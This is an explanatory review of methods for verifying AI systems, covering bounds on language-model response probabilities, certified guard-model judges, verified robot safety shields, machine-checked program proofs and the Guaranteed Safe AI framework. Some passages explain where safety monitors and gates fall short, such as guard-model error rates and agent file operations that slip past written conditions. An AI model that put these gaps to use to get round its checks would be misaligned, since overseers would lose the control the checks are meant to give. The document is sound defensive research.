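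*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a prompt is acceptable. It uses a fixed program, called an oracle, instead of a written specification to decide whether a response is acceptable. The verifier needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it suits developers checking their own models and anyone checking a model with public weights.

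### Growing a tree of responses

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER uses this to build a tree of possible responses:

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable text that is still unresolved.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model once and add a branch for each possible next token.
4. If the text is a finished response, let the oracle accept or reject it.
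5. Stop when every unresolved text has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

The bounds follow directly:

lower bound = total probability of the accepted responses

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected responses

Suppose the oracle has accepted responses with a total probability of 0.6 and rejected others with a total of 0.3, which leaves 0.1 unexplored. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.6 and 0.7, because the unexplored responses could all be unacceptable or all be acceptable. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and further searching can only narrow them.

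In a toy example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the oracle rejects any response that contains certain dangerous commands. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search runs the model eight times. It finds acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.58 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.09, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.58 and 0.91. The oracle could also reject unfinished responses as soon as a dangerous command appears. This would rule out all their continuations and lower the upper bound to 0.83. Early rejection is valid only if nothing the model adds later can make a rejected text acceptable. The oracle can't accept unfinished responses in the same way, because a dangerous command could still follow, so it is often easier to prove a prompt risky than safe.

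Expanding the most probable unfinished text first reaches a given tolerance in the fewest expansions. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so every verifier of this kind has to expand all the unfinished texts with probability above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands no others. To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most 500 next tokens at each step. It adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound, which keeps the bounds valid.

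### Tests on five models

The November 2026 revision of the paper covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, which means more than 10% of the probability goes to unacceptable responses. They call it safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. The table combines the results for all five models.

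| Task | What the oracle rejects | Maximum length | Risky | Safe | Open | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | email addresses from a fixed list | 16 tokens | 51% | 43% | 6% | 19 |
| Secure code | code that matches known insecure patterns | 32 tokens | 39% | 14% | 46% | 1,139 |
| Toxicity | text that a classifier scores as toxic | 32 tokens | 65% | 15% | 21% | 538 |

The prompts include adversarial instructions designed to make a model misbehave, so these rates do not describe everyday use. A prompt can count as "safe" even if it leads to an unacceptable response almost one time in ten.

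For comparison, the researchers built a verifier that samples random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Compared with this verifier, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on secure code, with fewer model runs. On privacy, the two methods' verdicts were nearly the same, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. Sampling runs the model for every token of every response, and a repeated response adds nothing to the total.

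Evaluators normally count the failures among randomly sampled responses and accept a small chance of error. If 30 out of 100 responses are unacceptable, the true probability of an unacceptable response is above 21% with 95% confidence, which is enough to call the prompt risky. BEAVER's advantage over this simpler method is that its bounds involve no sampling error.

The verdicts depend on the exact next-token probabilities, which vary slightly each time the model runs. Between two runs with identical settings, the verdict changed for 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. Rounding causes similar problems for verifiers of image classifiers.

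### Why long responses stay open

Longer responses spread the probability over more texts. Suppose a model's most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. The most likely response of 32 tokens has a probability of 3.4%, and the most likely one of 500 tokens about 10⁻²³. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search would stop before it finished any response longer than 65 tokens, and the bounds would stay at 0 and 1 unless the oracle rejected some of them early.

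A lower tolerance leaves fewer prompts open but requires many more model runs. For the smallest model on secure code, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the number of safe ones from 24 to 93. It also increased the average number of model runs from 219 to 6,126.

Refusals show the problem clearly, because a model can refuse in many ways, each with a small probability. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For each of ten prompts per task, they sampled 50 reasoning texts rather than searching all the possible reasoning, and bounded only the answer that followed. In the toxicity task, 301 of one model's 500 reasoning texts contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified only one of the 301 resulting answers as safe and left most of the others undecided.

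On secure code, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the oracle, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line, so the model had not necessarily changed its plan. Someone who read only the reasoning would still have missed the risk.

Verification is easier when decoding, the procedure that picks each token, is less random. If decoding always picks the most likely token, each prompt has only one response, so every prompt gets a verdict. Switching from ordinary random sampling to this setting changed the verdict for 163 of 300 secure-code prompts on the smallest model, so a guarantee for one decoding setting does not carry over to another.

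### Proving that a rare response is possible

Harmful responses from a well-trained model may be too rare for random sampling to find. If none of 100 sampled responses is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful response still runs from zero to 3.6%. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones. They use the difference between the model's average activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses as a direction for harmfulness. The search favours texts that are fairly probable and whose activations point in this direction.

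This direction is a feature like those that SAEs look for, so the proof benefits from interpretability. The direction is not guaranteed to be right, but a poor one would only make the search less efficient. The lower bound would still be valid, because each harmful response the search finds adds its exact probability to the bound.

For one prompt to a model with 3 billion parameters, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷ after processing 1,000 tokens. Sampling with the same budget gave a range from 0 to 5.2%. If a service received this prompt a million times a day, it would produce a harmful response at least once every two or three days on average. Other bounds in the paper are as low as 10⁻¹⁴ or less, too small to matter in practice. The method gives no upper bound, so it cannot show that a prompt is safe.

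Wadhwa and colleagues report that their own implementation of this method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. For one model on toxicity, for example, it certified 20 of 50 prompts, while BEAVER certified 47. But they count a prompt as risky only if its failure rate is above 10%, so the comparison doesn't test the rare failures that Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find.

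### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

If a model has few possible inputs, a verifier can build a tree for each one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies a similar method to a small transformer that plans how to manufacture a part. Each input has six features, such as the part's geometry and the required precision, which have only 7,840 possible combinations. The share of inputs whose lower bound reaches a chosen level is a lower bound on the share whose true probability reaches it. One version of the model got every test case right when it always picked the most likely token, but it assigned more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which random decoding would sometimes select.

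Nobody can list all the prompts that a chatbot will receive, so a guarantee that covers many prompts has to be statistical. Researchers choose a distribution, which assigns a probability to every prompt, then draw prompts from it independently and calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts that get an acceptable response. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. A Lumos program starts with a graph whose nodes represent things that can appear in a prompt. It picks some nodes at random, turns them into a prompt, and passes the model's response to a judge, which serves as the oracle.

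In one program, the nodes include a car, a barrier, an empty road and heavy rain. The program picks either the barrier or the empty road, a simulator draws the scene, and the model has to answer whether the car needs to stop. The program's choice determines the correct answer. A few meaningful variables replace thousands of pixels, as in the perception surrogates for taxiing and braking. Another program builds conversations, choosing each question based on whether the model complied with the previous one.

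Chaudhary and colleagues drew 200 scenes for each driving question and weather condition. They tested two models from 2023 and 2024 that accept images, each with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the car need to stop? | LLaVA-1.5 | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
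| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |

A change in the weather moved each of these intervals by far more than its width, so an interval for clear weather does not predict performance in rain.

BEAVER can also supply the result for each sampled prompt. On the privacy task, it certified one of the five models as risky on 145 of 300 random prompts. With 95% confidence, BEAVER would certify between 42.6% and 54.1% of prompts in the distribution as risky for that model. The true share of risky prompts could be higher than 54.1%, because prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided are not counted as risky here.

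### What 95% confidence covers

The 95% figure means that if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times with new samples, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. It does not mean that 95% of prompts are safe, or that the next response has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

Rare failures remain hard to rule out. To show at the same confidence level that the failure rate is below one in a million, researchers would need to test about 3.7 million prompts without a failure.

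The interval applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose a model answers ordinary questions perfectly but fails on every question in a rare dialect, and 1% of users write in that dialect. The failure rate is 1%. If the model is then launched in a region where 30% of users write in the dialect, the failure rate there is 30%. The original interval is still correct for the original users, but it doesn't cover the new ones. Attackers are an extreme case of a new user population, because they choose the prompts most likely to cause failures instead of drawing them at random.

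A new system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before each user's message, has a similar effect. It can change the probability of every token in every response, so both the trees and the sampled results must be recalculated. Chaudhary and colleagues also require that the judge keep no memory between samples and that its behaviour not change during the test. A judge that runs on a commercial model could break the second condition if the provider updated the model partway through.

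### Certifying the judge

The judge is often a language model itself, and it makes mistakes. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, calculate an upper bound on how often a judge mislabels responses as safe or unsafe. They do this with the same labelled examples that they used to train it. Normally this would be unreliable, because a judge may do well on its training examples only by having memorised them. PAC-Bayes theory allows for this by adding a penalty that depends on how many bits it takes to describe what the judge learned. A slightly simplified version of their bound, valid with 95% confidence, is

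true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and b is the description's length in bits. A short description leaves little room for memorising examples.

Lamb and colleagues start from guard models, which developers have already trained to recognise unsafe text, and keep the models' weights fixed. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adjustment is one number in each of 32 layers. With each number rounded to 2 bits and one shared 16-bit scale, the adjustment takes 80 bits, or 91 including the bits that encode its length. The penalty is about 16 percentage points with 1,344 examples and 1.1 points with 300,000. LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, needs at least 800,000 bits. Even with 300,000 examples, its penalty is 96 points, which makes the bound vacuous.

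On the largest of four benchmarks, the certified error rates for five guard models lie between 17% and 23%. The restricted adjustment raised the measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 points compared with LoRA. The certified bounds are informative, but a guard model that may be wrong about one response in five is a weak safeguard. The error rate also does not distinguish unsafe responses that the model misses from safe responses that it flags. If only 1% of a chatbot's responses are unsafe, a guard model that calls everything safe has an error rate of 1% and misses every unsafe response.

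Like the intervals for prompts, the certificate is no longer valid when the chatbot, its decoding, its system prompt or its users change. Researchers then need newly labelled examples to calculate a new one.

### What the oracle leaves out

To make a property like "harmful" expressible, an oracle replaces it with one that a program can check. The proof then applies to the program's results, which can differ from what people mean. BEAVER's privacy oracle looks for 3,294 known email addresses, so a response that reveals someone's home address would pass. The code oracle looks for known patterns and would miss a new kind of security flaw. All three oracles would also accept an empty response, and none checks past the 16th or 32nd token.

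Using a learned classifier as the oracle requires choosing an arbitrary threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the toxicity score above which the oracle rejects a text. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201. Each count is sound for the definition of toxic that its threshold sets.

Simple rules can also misclassify responses. In some of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues count a response as harmful if it contains any word from a short list. Some responses they found begin with a warning that the activity is illegal, and people might disagree about whether those are harmful. In the Lumos driving test, the model must say whether a right turn is possible, and the correct answer is always yes. In one rainy scene, Qwen2-VL answered that a turn was not advisable because of poor visibility. A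 careful driver might give the same answer, but the judge marks it as wrong, and Chaudhary and colleagues call the model's low score in rain a critical safety risk.

Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and adversarial tests use the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine those too. This is a fair defence of BEAVER as a replacement for such tests, but it does not justify reading the result as a proof about harm.

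A certified judge can close part of this gap. Suppose a judge accepts at least 95% of a model's responses over some distribution of prompts, and its certified error rate on the same distribution is at most 17%. Then at least 78% of the responses are acceptable by the standard of the people who labelled the examples. Subtracting the error rate does not give a valid bound for a single prompt, because a judge with a low average error can still be wrong about every response to that prompt.

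## Verifying a small component or an output instead of the large model

Bounds on a language model's responses cover one prompt or one distribution of prompts. A designer who wants a broader guarantee can apply it to a small component or to the outputs, so that nobody has to verify the large model. A small component with a few meaningful inputs can make the final decision, or a checker can accept only outputs that come with a proof.

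### A small network with the final decision

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give a small network the final decision over a robot's actions. Their system, FEARL, has two parts:

- The controller is a large pretrained model. It reads a camera image and an instruction, such as to drive to the red target, and condenses them into 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1.
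- The safety module is a network with two layers of 32 units. It reads the controller's numbers and a few sensor measurements, and chooses the action.

In the indoor task, a wheeled robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Its safety module receives 11 distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. The beams fan out over the 180 degrees in front of the robot, and each gives a distance from 0 to 3 metres. One of the five safety rules is:

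If beams 5, 6 and 7 all measure at most 0.2 metres, the action is not "forward".

The rule has to hold for every combination of controller numbers between −1 and 1. Even if the controller completely misreads the image, its numbers stay within this range, so the guarantee still applies. These 12 numbers replace the space of all images and instructions, and together with the 11 distances they form a 23-dimensional box.

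The verifier, ε-ProVe, searches this box for smaller boxes in which the module obeys the rules. It relies on random points, so its certificate is statistical, unlike a proof from Reluplex. With 99.99% confidence, the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume.

A program called a shield can overrule the module. If the current input lies in the certified region, the robot carries out the module's action unchanged. Otherwise, the shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

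| Task | Sensor inputs | Certified volume | Violation rate without / with shield | Success rate without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | position | 99.4% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 distances | 78.9% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 11 distances | 91.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor | position and heading | 82.7% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

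The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions. With the pretrained robot model, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, though Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. They also tested a physical robot, which had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on and collided in 28% of runs with it off. It reached its target in 61% of runs either way. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be up to 15%.

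The certificate itself promises less than the table suggests, because it measures volume and a robot does not visit all parts of the box equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove, with the same 99.99% confidence, that

violation rate ≤ 0.005 × certified share × highest density

The density is how often the robot visits a region divided by how often it would if it spread its time evenly over the box. If the indoor robot spent all its time in 1% of the box, the density would reach at least 100 there, and the bound would be 39% or more. The real inputs probably fill much less than 1%, since three of the custom controller's 12 numbers only mark which of three targets to approach. So the absence of violations in the table is mainly a test result.

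These rules are simple enough that a program could check every action against all five at every step, which would give an exact guarantee without ε-ProVe. Corsi and colleagues argue that such checks become slow when actions are continuous and there are many constraints. They also want to know before deployment how often the shield might have to intervene, and the certified volume gives a rough indication.

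### Obstacles that the sensor misses

The proof does not guarantee that the 11 distances describe the room correctly. The engineers who choose, mount and calibrate the sensor are responsible for that, and Corsi and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on proper calibration.

The module could satisfy all five rules and still drive into some obstacles. The LiDAR scans a single horizontal plane, so it misses a table top above that plane. Each rule requires at least two neighbouring beams to be short, so a chair leg that only one beam hits triggers none of them. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software enters 3 metres, the same value as for open space. This is reasonable in a large hall, but a glass door that deflects the beam would also look like open space.

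A distance sensor is still much easier to check than a generative model that stands in for a camera, because an engineer can compare the sensor's readings with a tape measure. Failures elsewhere in the system also matter less, because the rules use only the LiDAR. In one run on the physical robot, the tracking system reported the wrong position, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles. The outdoor robot's rules depend entirely on its reported position and heading, so it would not have this protection.

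The choice of variables also limits which rules can be written. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. No rule about 11 distances can express this requirement, and a rule that refers to cups would need a network to recognise them, which brings back the problem of images.

### Theorems about programs

When a model's output is a program, a verifier can check the program instead of the model. A processor's instruction set defines exactly how each instruction changes the computer's memory, so the instructions and the input determine everything a simple program does. This makes it possible to state formally a property such as "the program never writes outside its memory." "The advice is harmless" cannot be stated formally because there is no comparable definition of what a paragraph of advice does to its reader.

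Suppose a program copies a message into a 16-byte space. If the message length n is more than 16, the program first sets n to 16. It then copies the bytes numbered 0 to n − 1. Every write goes to a position below n, and n is at most 16, so no write falls outside the space. This argument covers messages of every length. If the programmer had typed 17 instead of 16 in both places, the step "n is at most 16" would fail, and any 17-byte message would be a counterexample.

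Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, the result of a collaboration with the startup Theorem. The starting point was a collection of fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems in a few weeks. Each has this form:

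For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition in the code that the program checks as it runs. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. As in the 16-byte example, coverage comes from the structure of the code, not from trying inputs.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a program for checking formal proofs, verified them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is too much for anyone to read, but no one needs to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has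 to try again. The prompt that produced the proof doesn't matter either, so the only relevant input space is the program's.

The libraries already existed, so Claude contributed only the proofs and some repairs. OpenNET reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The same kind of check would work on code that a model had written.

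Each theorem also covers only one entry point of a library, compiled as a single-threaded RISC-V program with a fixed amount of memory, and relies on a mathematical model of Linux. The size limit is the easiest condition to meet, because a service can refuse files of 64 MB or more. A system that uses a camera has no similar way to keep unusual scenes out of its input.

The processor is a more serious restriction. Most servers use x86 processors, which have different instructions, so the RISC-V proofs do not carry over. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first such proof published. Both projects verify the compiled program rather than its source code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result.

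### Programs that never crash and are still wrong

A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses this term for faults where software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work but rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login program that accepts an empty password can run without ever crashing.

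Proving a stronger theorem requires a written statement of what the program should do. The compression format zlib has one, and OpenNET reports that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard. Most software has no such document, so somebody has to write the specification first.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this is now the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer asked a model to translate a software kit into the proof language Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs are real, but point out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification. If one AI system writes the program, the Lean version and the specification, a single misunderstanding could end up in all three. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells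 verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but their argument does not depend on that interest.

Code around the verified part can also fail. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a decade of work on verified cryptographic libraries. Large verified components remained free of bugs, but bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified code connecting them to the rest of the system.

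### Certificates around a language model

Language models mostly produce text or actions, not programs, but ordinary software usually processes these outputs before anyone acts on them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes to verify that software and leave the model unverified. For each response, the system issues a certificate that Lean can check.

One type of certificate concerns answers based on retrieved documents. The system splits an answer into separate claims and records whether the documents support or contradict each one. A gate then blocks the answer if the contradicted claims carry too much weight. Suppose a treatment recommendation contains 20 equally important claims. The documents support 19 of them, but the drug's official label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys can tolerate it. A score based only on support would be 95%,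 but a gate that allows at most 1% contradiction would block the answer. Lean can prove that the gate blocks every answer whose recorded contradictions exceed the limit.

Lean cannot prove that the labels "support" and "contradict" are right. Koomullil lists five such assumptions, which people or machine-learning models have to supply:

- which rewordings keep the meaning of a text
- whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim
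- how an answer splits into claims
- how reliable each step of a chain of reasoning is
- that the examples used for calibration are independent draws from one source

If a model wrongly labels the kidney claim as supported, the certificate is still valid and the dangerous recommendation goes out. Koomullil acknowledges this and argues that naming the assumptions is better than hiding them inside a confidence score. That is true, but an auditor still has to measure how often each assumption fails.

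On a question-answering benchmark, the gate caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. The test protocol changed several times before this result, so an independent repetition would be useful.

A second type of certificate requires each action of an AI agent to meet written conditions, such as deleting files only in its own folder. In a test, the checker blocked 67% of unsafe file operations, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns and a target of 95%. The rest got through because the written conditions did not cover them, although every proof was correct.

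Koomullil also combines certificates for successive stages of a pipeline. If each stage i tolerates a change of size mᵢ and magnifies changes by a factor gᵢ, the whole pipeline tolerates an initial change of

min over all stages i of mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁)

If three stages each tolerate a change of 0.1 and magnify changes fivefold, the limit on the input change is 0.1 / 25 = 0.004. The guarantee shrinks quickly as stages are added, as with bounds on the layers of a network.

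### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for such designs. An AI system would need approval from a verifier before its outputs take effect. The verifier would use a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.

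A verifier needs a world model because most harm happens outside the computer. For example, a program can compare a proposed DNA sequence with a list of known pathogens, but whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on biology. Without a world model, a verifier can check only the relation between inputs and outputs, which is all that most guarantees for neural networks cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives three levels of each.

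| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a causal model that experts have fully audited | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | the intuitions of human judges | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | improvised tests | an automated search for failures | a proof short enough for people to read |

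The generative models that replace a camera are weak world models on this scale. FEARL's rules and the no-crash property are intermediate specifications. The proposal's examples include a household robot that must clean, fetch things and ensure that no one is harmed, which requires far more than not driving forward when something is 20 centimetres away.

### Whether the hard part has only moved

The main criticism of the proposal is that it moves the difficulty from the AI system to the world model and the specification. The world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and nobody knows how to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both problems, noting that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world, and that a simpler substitute for "harm" may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it.

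They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for the model's errors, but it can be weak. With an error probability of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. For people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict, they suggest a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider. But if the set includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of a car at any moment, the verifier will reject almost any plan in which the car moves.

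Another reply is that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument seems weaker, because a system's ability to predict the world does not give people a model they can inspect. A proof also has to cover every plan, which is harder than finding the one working plan an attacker needs.

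Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders could challenge them. Software could also monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a simpler backup system when an assumption fails. In some domains, the world model is also much simpler than the system under test. The rules of chess, for instance, are far shorter than any description of how to play well.

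The verifier has improved the most since 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI could do much of it. The library proofs confirm this. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, describes a surge of interest among engineers and points to Signal Shot, a project to verify a major application end to end. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers formal verification mainstream now, but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system verified.

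These successes come from software, where the world model describes a processor and an operating system that people designed and documented. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope for verified medical diagnosis and verified interventions in the climate. Those would need models of the human body and the atmosphere, and making proofs easier to produce does not by itself make such models more accurate.
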